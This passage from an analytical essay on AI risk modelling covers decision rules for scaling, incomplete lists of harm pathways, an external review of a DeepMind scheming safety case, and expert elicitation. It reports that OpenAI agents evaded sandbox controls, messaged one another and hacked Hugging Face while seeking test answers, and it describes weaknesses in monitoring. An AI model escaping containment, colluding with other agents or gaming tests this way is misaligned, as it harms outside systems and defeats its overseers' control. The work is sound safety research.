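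For a developer, the third premise is the easiest to dispute. Better safeguards may lead to a more powerful AI if the developer scales further whenever its safeguards improve, but not if it decides in advance how capable it will let its models become and sticks to that. Other developers might also copy the safeguards and use them to scale further. Whether a safety measure reduces expected harm therefore depends on what it causes developers to do next, and an expected utility calculation that omits this can rank the wrong action highest.

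### The chance that the argument is wrong

When the stakes are high enough to make the break-even chance a few in a million, a developer needs a very low estimate of $p$ to justify scaling. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why it shouldn't take such an estimate at face value. An argument gives the probability of a catastrophe $X$ only on the condition that the argument is sound. If $A$ means that it is sound,

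$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a harm model gives a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the risk is one in a thousand if it does. Then

$$P(X) = 0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000011$$

The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the model's own figure. This difference wouldn't change the decision if the break-even chance were 0.5%. If it were 6 in a million, scaling would maximise expected utility under the model's figure but not under the corrected one.

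A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They advise looking for errors separately in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations. A harm model for AI is probably weakest in the first two. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, the total in the example rises to about 2 in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from the second term, so the model's own estimate hardly affects the total.

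Physicists faced the same problem with the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which one of them put the chance of a disaster involving black holes at less than $10^{-40}$. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger, so the figure alone is little reassurance.

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than estimated, but only slightly, because the estimate is already close to zero. A low estimate can still be useful after the correction if a second, independent argument supports it. If that argument also gives one in a million and has a 1% chance of being flawed, both fail in only one in 10,000 cases, and the total risk drops to about 1.1 in a million. Independence is hard to achieve if the same experts supply the estimates for both arguments.

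### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Many people think expected utility is the wrong rule under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. We can compare several other rules using the running example. Suppose the developer could also scale with strict safeguards, which reduce the gain to \$300 billion and cut the risk by 90%. The table shows the net result in billions of dollars for three values of $p$, the risk without those safeguards. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best one at the same value of $p$.

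| Option | $p$ = 0.01% | $p$ = 0.5% | $p$ = 5% | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale now | 490 | 0 | −4,500 | −4,500 | 4,500 |
| Scale with strict safeguards | 299 | 250 | −200 | −200 | 200 |
| Don't scale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 490 |

A cautious way to use a range of probabilities is to reject an option only if some other option beats it across the whole range. The developer needs a causal model good enough to justify both ends of the range, but doesn't have to say where in the range the true probability lies. In the example, this rule rejects none of the options. Critics rightly complain that it often fails to give an answer, but it can show what would settle the question. Strict safeguards are best whenever $p$ is between about 0.22% and 3%, so researchers could stop once they had narrowed the range to within those limits.

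To choose the option with the least bad worst case, a developer needs to know only which outcomes are possible and how bad they are, not how likely they are. Under this rule, the developer in the table would not scale. But somebody can nearly always imagine a disaster, and refusing to scale could also end badly, for example if a less careful competitor takes the lead. If every option could end in extinction, the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. A defender of the rule can limit it to disasters with a credible pathway, but then needs a causal model to decide which pathways are credible.

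Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule. It picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which here means scaling with strict safeguards. Gan uses it to choose a fixed policy for a regulator who doesn't yet know how productive safety research will be, and finds that committing early loses little unless the research also makes AI more capable. The rule requires considerable causal modelling, since the regulator has to work out how each policy would do in each case. A known weakness is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others, even if nobody would choose the new one. That matters less if the regulator has already considered all the serious options.

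Under robust choice, the developer picks an option that does acceptably under every model anyone takes seriously. If the developer will accept a loss of at most \$250 billion under any model and wants a gain under most of them, strict safeguards are again the only option that qualifies. Robust choice takes more causal modelling than maximising expected utility, because it needs several models. It also fails if all the models share a mistake. Supporters reply that comparing many models shows which assumptions a plan depends on, so the developer can watch for signs that one of those assumptions is false.

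Regulators in older industries often set a fixed risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. With a fixed tolerance, a developer doesn't have to put a value on gains, but it needs a causal model that supports an upper estimate of the risk. If the tolerance is 0.1%, strict safeguards would be enough in the example if $p$ is 0.5% but not if it is 5%, so the decision still depends on the disputed estimate of $p$. A fixed limit also applies equally to a model that would cure diseases and one that would write slightly better advertisements. The regulator can reply that it considered such benefits when it set the limit.

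### Whether to stop when nobody can model the risk

The precautionary view is that a developer that can't model the risk shouldn't scale. Its supporters argue that a catastrophe may be permanent while a delay can end, and that whoever imposes a risk on others should have to show that it is small. Under this rule, a credible sketch of one pathway to catastrophe is enough to stop a training run, and that takes very little causal modelling. Going ahead takes far more, because the developer has to show that all the pathways together add an acceptably small risk.

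One worry is that precaution would forbid almost everything, since anyone can claim that a new technology might end the world. This objection is known as Pascal's mugging, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply isn't enough by itself. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguments that assign about a 1% chance to an extreme claim without new evidence and then rely on the enormous stakes to reach their conclusion. Supporters of precaution would do better to ask for a pathway to disaster whose steps other people can examine, which would exclude most invented disasters.

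A more serious objection is that waiting also has consequences. People die of diseases that better AI might cure, the dangers of existing technology continue, and other developers may carry on. Bostrom adds that a pause could push work into secret or military programmes, or end in a sudden jump in capabilities if chips and algorithms improved in the meantime. *Big Bang, Low Bar* itself holds that when doing nothing is an option, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. Its example is the engineers of the space shuttle *Challenger*, who had no large trials to rely on when they warned against the launch.

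This objection seems decisive against a ban that lasts until someone has a complete causal model, because nobody may ever have one. It is much weaker against a pause with a time limit and a list of things to find out. Maximising expected utility may also favour such a pause, as it did when a year's delay cost \$50 billion and the tests had a reasonable chance of catching the danger. The two approaches differ once the developer would learn nothing from further delay. Maximising expected utility then means acting on the best available estimate, however poor, while a strict precautionary rule still requires waiting.

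## Whether the list of harm pathways can be complete enough

A developer needs an upper bound on its risk to show that the risk is within a fixed tolerance. Adding up the risks from the pathways it has modelled gives a lower bound, because any missing pathway can only raise the total.

### Why a sum over known pathways is a lower bound

Let $K$ be the event that a listed pathway leads to a catastrophe, and $U$ the event that an unlisted one does. The chance of a catastrophe $H$ is then

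$$P(H) = P(K) + P(U \text{ and not } K) \ge P(K)$$

Suppose a developer has modelled three pathways, with yearly probabilities of 3, 2 and 1 in 10,000, and the tolerance is 10 in 10,000. The three add up to 6 in 10,000, so the total risk is within the tolerance only if the unlisted pathways add at most 4 in 10,000. The list therefore has to cover at least 60% of the true risk.

| Share of the risk that the list covers | Listed pathways (per 10,000) | Unlisted pathways | Total | Within tolerance? |
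|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 10 | Just |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 12 | No |
| 20% | 6 | 24 | 30 | No |

The developer can't tell from its three models which row is true, and safeguards make this harder. If the third row is true and the developer halves the risk from every listed pathway, the sum of the listed risks falls from 6 to 3, but the total risk falls only from 12 to 9. The list then covers a third of the total risk instead of half.

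The sum is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed pathways aren't too high. A cautious developer could double each estimate and report 12, which might well exceed the true total. But the amount it adds this way is unrelated to how many pathways it has missed.

Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop similarly said that many current risk models may work only as lower bounds. A lower bound is good enough for comparing safeguards or finding the most important pathways, but much less useful for safety assurance. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-established catalogues of attacks.

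A lower bound can still be enough to decide against scaling. If the risk from the three pathways added up to 15 in 10,000, the developer would already be over the limit and wouldn't need to look for a fourth.

### Harms that no single model causes

Some pathways are missing because of how developers define a catastrophe. Anthropic's first scaling policy, which Kasirzadeh takes as the main example, covered devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without the model. Kasirzadeh objects to this definition for two reasons.

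Several models may together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. Suppose an attack has two steps. Model X succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 1% of the time, while model Y succeeds at the first 1% of the time and at the second 80% of the time. An attacker with only one of the models completes the attack 0.8% of the time, so each model would pass a test that allows a success rate of up to 1%. An attacker who uses each model for the step it does better succeeds 64% of the time. A developer could test its own models in pairs, but 20 models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and most of the models may belong to other companies. Harm could also build up as people automate one area of life after another, even if no single system is dangerous.

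Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators to predict how models would interact, which is close to the disaster simulation the 2023 forum commenter wanted. But Kasirzadeh expects the results to be hard to apply to the real world, and warns against relying on simulators as the only safeguard.

The other objection concerns indirect causes. Advanced AI might set off an international arms race that ends in a conflict, or misinformation might gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions. The model would not have "directly caused" the harm in either case. The arms race matters especially for scaling, because a rival may react to news of a training run before anyone has used the model. Testing the model can't reveal this pathway, since it starts with the decision to train. Kasirzadeh would like researchers to simulate long causal chains, but concedes that predicting indirect effects far ahead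 is enormously complex.

The requirement that the harm "wouldn't have occurred without" the model also excludes harms that more than one model would have been enough to cause. If three companies each release a model that is enough on its own to start the same conflict, the conflict would still have happened if any one of them had held back, so none of the models meets the definition. Asking how much each release raises the probability of harm would avoid some of these gaps, though the last company to release could still claim that its model added nothing to that probability.

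Both objections seem right, but they don't mean that every developer must model world politics. A developer can reasonably leave such harms out of its safety case if it says so and some other body, such as a government, takes responsibility for them. The danger is that every developer leaves them out and nobody else takes them on.

### Safety as a property of the whole world

The forum commenter goes further, claiming that safety is a property of the whole world. Europe in 1913 illustrates this. Its governments had made alliances largely for protection, and a year later those alliances helped turn a regional conflict into a general war. Someone who studied a single treaty could easily have missed the danger. Similarly, AI systems that run companies and news organisations might each pass every test and still be dangerous together, because people have come to depend on them so much.

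Some safety claims depend on the machine itself, such as whether it can make a certain pathogen. But whether a persuasive chatbot is safe depends on who uses it, what else they read and how their institutions work, and all of these change after the developer has finished its list of harm pathways. For claims like this, even a list that was complete on the day of release would go out of date.

The example also points to a less demanding kind of model, which describes how a shock spreads and doesn't have to list the possible shocks. In 1913 nobody could have listed the assassination in Sarajevo as the start of a war, but an observer could have seen that the alliances might spread a war whatever started it. An analyst might similarly count the hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on the same AI system, because one fault in it would affect them all at once.

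### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that completeness is a problem even within one company. They examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend.

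Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the best humans and had situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims hold, nobody has to list the pathways to harm.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. Their backgrounds included safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on safety cases before. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe. Henry Papadatos, who helped conceive the review, also co-wrote the paper by Touzet and colleagues that calls for harm models,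 so it isn't surprising that the review gives pathways a large role.

Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They found no description of the system in use, so they drew up a model with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the AI's work. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

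They then brainstormed pathways to severe harm and worked out four:

| Pathway | Situational awareness | Stealth | Plausibility, in the reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems that it helps to build, and a later model takes advantage | Probably needed | Generally not needed | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff hand so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to control them | Not needed | Not needed | High without strong oversight |
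| A misaligned model causes the harm itself | Less needed than Google DeepMind assumes | Less needed than Google DeepMind assumes | From low to medium–high, depending on the harm |
| An employee's mistake gives a model too much access | Helpful but not needed | Helpful but not needed | Moderate without extra defences |

These pathways directly tested Google DeepMind's theory. If severe harm can occur without stealth or situational awareness, showing that a model lacks them doesn't show that it is safe. Two of the four pathways need neither ability. In the third row, the software around the model can make up for what the model lacks, for instance by storing information about the model's surroundings between sessions.

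The reviewers also looked for real cases in which people under ordinary oversight had done great damage without special stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

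The Knight Capital loss is well below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to refute Google DeepMind's premise that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because CrowdStrike's staff were not hiding anything. A schemer would at least have to make a harmful change look like honest work, but that may take much less skill than Google DeepMind's threshold, which is set at the level of the best humans.

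The reviewers also found weaknesses in the tests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests posed essentially the same problem, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model couldn't do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

Their most important criticism for scaling may be about how long the case stays valid. Google DeepMind meant it to cover immediate successors for about four months. The reviewers point out that during that time the company would be working to give its models some of the abilities they must lack for the safety case to hold, because planning and awareness of context also make a product more useful. A developer that relies on such a case while training its next model is therefore trying to build abilities that would make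 one of the case's premises false.

The reviewers concluded that the safety case had important gaps by the standard of rigour a deployment decision would require. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field and not to Google DeepMind alone, and said it was unclear whether the company had used the case to make such a decision or had published it as research. They gave no probabilities for their pathways and did not claim that severe harm would occur. Their work shows that Google DeepMind had not established which abilities severe harm requires, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

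### The Hugging Face incident as a test of the lists

The reviewers' April 2026 paper included two dangers that became real within three months. One was that a badly isolated test environment could let an agent reach outside systems. The other was that many copies of a model, each with limited access, might pool that access, though the reviewers were unsure whether models could yet communicate in this way.

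According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's summary of their figures, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack.

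The incident resembles the reviewers' fourth pathway, in which people create unsafe conditions and a model needs no hostile plan. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to pass the test, and that OpenAI found no malicious intent. For a badly isolated test environment, the reviewers had listed hacking skill and long-term planning as necessary, and stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary. A safety case based on a model's inability to scheme would have given little protection here.

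For an earlier METR study, described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks at Anthropic working out how a hostile model could set up an unauthorised deployment there without getting caught.

Published threat models therefore outlined the pathway, but they did not include what happened in July. In the reviewers' scenario, a researcher mistakenly gives a single agent unrestricted internet access. In July, OpenAI's agents worked together to find previously unknown flaws in the software. The reviewers had described cooperation between agents separately, as a topic for further study, and had not combined it with the test environment. That combination defeated the controls, and listing every combination of dangers is much harder than listing each danger separately.

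In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. The confluence may have been unexpected, but it is doubtful that it was rare, because the three events were not independent. Agents that were stuck on their tasks asked one another for help. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. An analyst who multiplied three small probabilities, one for each event, would have badly underestimated the risk.

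OpenAI also had warnings before the break-in. Agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen both the messages and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI later concluded that one of its monitoring systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running on these tests. A longer list of pathways might therefore have made little difference unless someone had used it to decide what to monitor and when to stop.

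The independent investigation provides little information about those earlier weeks. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what is publicly known about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI itself.

One incident is also a limited test of the list. An entry such as "an agent escapes from a test environment" will match many possible events, so a match is weaker evidence for the list than it looks. The damage OpenAI describes fell far short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm. The incident shows that AI agents can complete the early steps of a pathway to such harm, but it provides no evidence about how likely the later steps are.

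### Searching from both ends

Searching in both directions, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, is one way to miss fewer pathways. Working forward from "the model is good at finding software flaws" might lead to an attack nobody had considered. Working backward from "a hospital network shuts down" might lead to an accident that involves no attacker. Each search can find pathways the other misses, but neither will find one whose starting point and outcome are both unfamiliar.

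Two teams can also search separately. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend that outsiders draw up their own pathways and compare them with the developer's, preferably before they have seen the developer's list. The overlap even gives a rough idea of how much both teams have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds $n_1$ pathways, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

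$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 20 pathways and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to think of the same obvious pathways, which makes the estimate too low. The method also ignores how probable each pathway is, and one of the missing five could carry more risk than the other 29 together. It is better at showing that a list is incomplete than that it is nearly complete.

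### Steps that all pathways share

A developer can avoid much of the search for harm pathways by blocking a step that every pathway requires. This works best when the step is physical and narrow, such as making a particular pathogen. Google DeepMind tried this approach with mental abilities, but reviewers soon found ways around them, partly because the people and software working with a model can supply abilities it lacks.

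For an attack like the one in July, the shared step is a connection to the outside world. OpenAI tightened its controls on such connections after July, but they failed again in September. A developer that blocks a shared step still has to list the ways around the block, but this list is shorter than a full list of pathways, and engineers can keep testing it. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that one overlooked flaw is not enough to defeat it.

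### Probability for the unlisted

Another reply is to accept that the list is incomplete and set aside part of the tolerance for whatever is missing. In the opening example, a regulator might reserve 4 of the 10 in 10,000, leaving 6 for the listed pathways. Ord and colleagues make a similar allowance for the chance that an argument is wrong.

The hard part is choosing the size of the reserve. Past incidents can help a little. If 40 incidents have occurred and 6 of them were the only one of their kind, a standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

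$$\frac{6}{40} = 15\%$$

This works only while future incidents arise in much the same way as past ones, which is in doubt whenever a developer trains a more capable model. It also does not indicate how bad a new kind of incident would be.

A developer that chooses its own reserve can pick whatever figure lets it pass, so the regulator should fix the figure before seeing the developer's sum. A reserve mainly helps by preventing exaggerated claims of safety. A reserve of 4 in 10,000 is 4,000 times the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration. To meet that limit, a developer would have to argue that everything it failed to think of adds less than one in ten million to the risk. For a general-purpose model, it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

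### Revising the list after an incident

A developer can also use each incident to look for harm pathways missing from its list. METR wants independent investigators to establish the causes of serious misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would ask whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

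OpenAI's first response in July shows why a quick repair may not be enough. On 5 July, its staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The staff closed the routes they knew of, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI had fixed particular flaws but still assumed that agents in separate environments would act separately.

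In its later analysis, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Giving up an assumption like that can add many pathways to the list at once, including some that have not yet led to an incident. This helps address OpenAI's warning that future incidents may not resemble this one. But learning this way requires that smaller incidents happen first, that someone notices them, and that the developer waits for the analysis before training a more capable model.

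## Whether harm models can be validated

A harm model can include every pathway and still have the wrong probabilities, or an arrow where there is no influence. Modelers usually find such errors by comparing a model's predictions with what happens. Insurers can check a model of flood losses against flood records, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and harm models are meant to help prevent the events that would create one. Jackson and colleagues report that the experts at their workshop considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field and left the problem unresolved.

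Building up a record of outcomes to check harm models against would take far too long. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

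Suppose someone wanted to learn from experience which of these figures is right. A single epidemic would favour the higher one by five to one. A year without an epidemic would favour the lower one only by 0.997 to 0.985, and the evidence would take about 250 quiet years to reach 20 to one:

$$\left(\frac{0.997}{0.985}\right)^{250} \approx 20$$

The question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* was about 2028, so the study will eventually have one outcome to compare with its forecasts.

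### How far experts agree

Most numbers in a harm model come from expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to one step of an attack on a large company, creating and installing malware. Professional forecasters had already estimated that criminals without AI would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts looked at five exercises from the Cybench benchmark that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each exercise, they estimated the criminals' chance of success with a language model that could solve that exercise but none harder.

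The team invited twenty experts. Seven answered every question, and the team later excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were asked. The experts thought the language models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

That last range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. Group A argued that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks are much messier than exercises, and that few people know how to get the best results from a language model.

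In the second exercise, Group A's first estimates ranged from 35% to 55%. After five minutes of discussion, they ranged from 35% to 45%, while Group B's ended at 27–28%. Discussion halved the spread within Group A, but the gap between the two groups' averages shrank only from 16 points to 14. Someone who saw only one group would have concluded that the experts broadly agreed.

The two groups disagreed about whether skill at exercises causes success in real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises won't settle this, and recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly. They also found that experts had made slightly different assumptions, for instance about whether the model could solve an exercise once or every time.

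Modellers could instead ask experts to estimate the overall risk rather than each step. In a comment under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post about these models, one of the modellers objects that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. They would probably have very different scenarios in mind if asked about a whole attack.

An elicitation team can test its experts beforehand with questions whose answers it knows. If an expert gives twenty ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer, about eighteen of them should. Touzet and colleagues recommend including calibration in any formal elicitation. The test can expose overconfidence about familiar matters, but an expert who passes may still be badly wrong about something that has never happened.

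Forecasts of AI progress are a more relevant test. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but it underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 percentage points. The cyber models described earlier use Cybench scores to estimate risk, so a developer who relied on the median forecast would have estimated the risk of a considerably weaker AI model. Some forecasters seem not to have extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking benchmark.

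### Asking language models instead

People who know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce, so some researchers have language models give estimates in their place. Jackson and colleagues summarise a 2025 report by Quarks and colleagues, which found that simulated experts gave coherent estimates that changed in plausible directions, but did not show that the estimates were accurate. Researchers usually test simulated experts by comparing them with human ones, and a close match shows only that the two agree. In the malware workshop, the human groups disagreed with each other.

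In the ransomware comparison from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, the language model's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its simulated experts disagreed with one another less than people did and were less consistent about how uncertain they were. They also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI model that could solve harder tasks, which never happened in the human estimates. An AI model that solves harder tasks should not be less help to an attacker, so this kind of error can be noticed without data on real attacks.

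The low disagreement may come from asking one language model to play several people. If the errors of any two experts have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ experts carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five human experts are worth 2.3 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, five simulated experts are worth 1.1. The simulated panel would look more certain while knowing less.

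*Scalable Delphi* (2026) put the questions from the malware workshop to panels of language models. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 ranked the exercises in the same order as people did but gave systematically higher estimates, differing from one human panel by 12.8 points on average. The largest gap was on an exercise for which the language models gave 51–61% and people gave 30–39%. Experts in the original workshop had noticed that this exercise took people longer than its technical difficulty would suggest, and the language models' estimates may not have reflected this. But in the ransomware study, Barrett, Murray and colleagues suspected that their simulated experts underestimated the total risk. The direction of the bias apparently depends on the language model and the questions.

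Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper worry, which is that simulated experts are built on the same technology as the systems whose risks they estimate. Language models may share blind spots about what language models can do. A model that recognised the purpose of the questions might also subtly distort its answers. Lowering each of five factors by 20% would cut their product by about two thirds, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, and a reviewer who checked the factors one at a time could easily find each one reasonable. Jackson and colleagues would not rule out simulated experts, given how few human experts are available, but they want human oversight and much more testing.

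### A trial of one step

Researchers can sometimes replace a guess about one step in a harm model with an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff taught them laboratory safety but no methods, and the people who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

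The trial's main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Specialists and generalist forecasters had predicted this number in a separate survey, and Hong and colleagues had made their own assumptions about it when they chose the trial's size.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Survey forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
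| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

These percentages come from only five people in the internet group and four in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out that language models more than double a novice's chance of success, as the forecasters expected. It does rule out the forecasters' figure of 27%. The forecasters also predicted 15 extra successes per 100 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the range of 9 fewer to 6 more that a rough calculation from the trial gives. A harm model that used the survey forecast would therefore have overestimated the added risk from this step by at least a factor of two, even if the ratio had been right.

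Language models may still have helped participants in the trial. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

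A larger trial would narrow these ranges but would take a lot of laboratory time. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, each spending about 150 hours in the laboratory.

Even a precise result would cover only part of a pathway. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. They had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the group with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. A determined attacker might use them better. The trial also didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

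The trial's date matters most for decisions about scaling. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, but participants had them only for the last few weeks, and more specialised biology tools have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the frontier. When a developer is deciding whether to train a model, researchers can test only its predecessor, so the result of such a trial may be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

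The result also supports Group B's doubts, raised in the malware workshop, about inferring real-world success from test scores. By the time of the trial, language models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, yet they gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. But hacking doesn't require manual dexterity or the ability to recognize healthy cells, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can handle a messy real target. The gap between test scores and real-world success is probably smaller for cyberattacks than for laboratory work, so a correction for that gap derived in one field may not apply in the other.

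### What incident records can test

Some harms are common enough for modellers to compare predictions directly with outcomes. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts AI will multiply losses by ten. If no such rise appears in the following years, the modellers know they have to revise the model, whereas a prediction that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

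Real records rarely allow such a clean test. Suppose reported attacks rise from 100 to 150 a year, while the share of attacks that victims report rises from 25% to 30%. The true number of attacks has then risen from 400 to 500, an increase of 25%, although reports rose by 50%. These figures also don't show how many of the extra 100 attacks depended on AI.

According to Jackson and colleagues, databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. Damage estimates for the same kind of incident vary widely between sources, and developers tend to publicise good results more than failures. Comparison with a world without AI is also getting harder, because as attackers come to use AI routinely, modellers will find fewer attacks that they can be sure took place without it. Experiments with recruited participants may then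 be the only way to estimate uplift.

Better reporting would help with some of this. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because airlines hesitated to share data with their regulator. They suggested a similar independent body for AI, along with legal protection for people who report in good faith. Such a body could collect reports of near misses, which are more frequent than disasters and therefore more useful for testing a model, although the reports couldn't show what would have happened if a near miss had gone further.

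### The record in nuclear power and the chemical industry

Nuclear engineers faced the same doubts in the 1970s. When work began on the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a technical adviser asked whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how", according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. The study drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the US regulator partly rejected its findings.

The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reactors around the world have now run for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that estimate implies about one melted core. Three major accidents have destroyed five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the expected number were one, the chance of five or more would be 0.4%.

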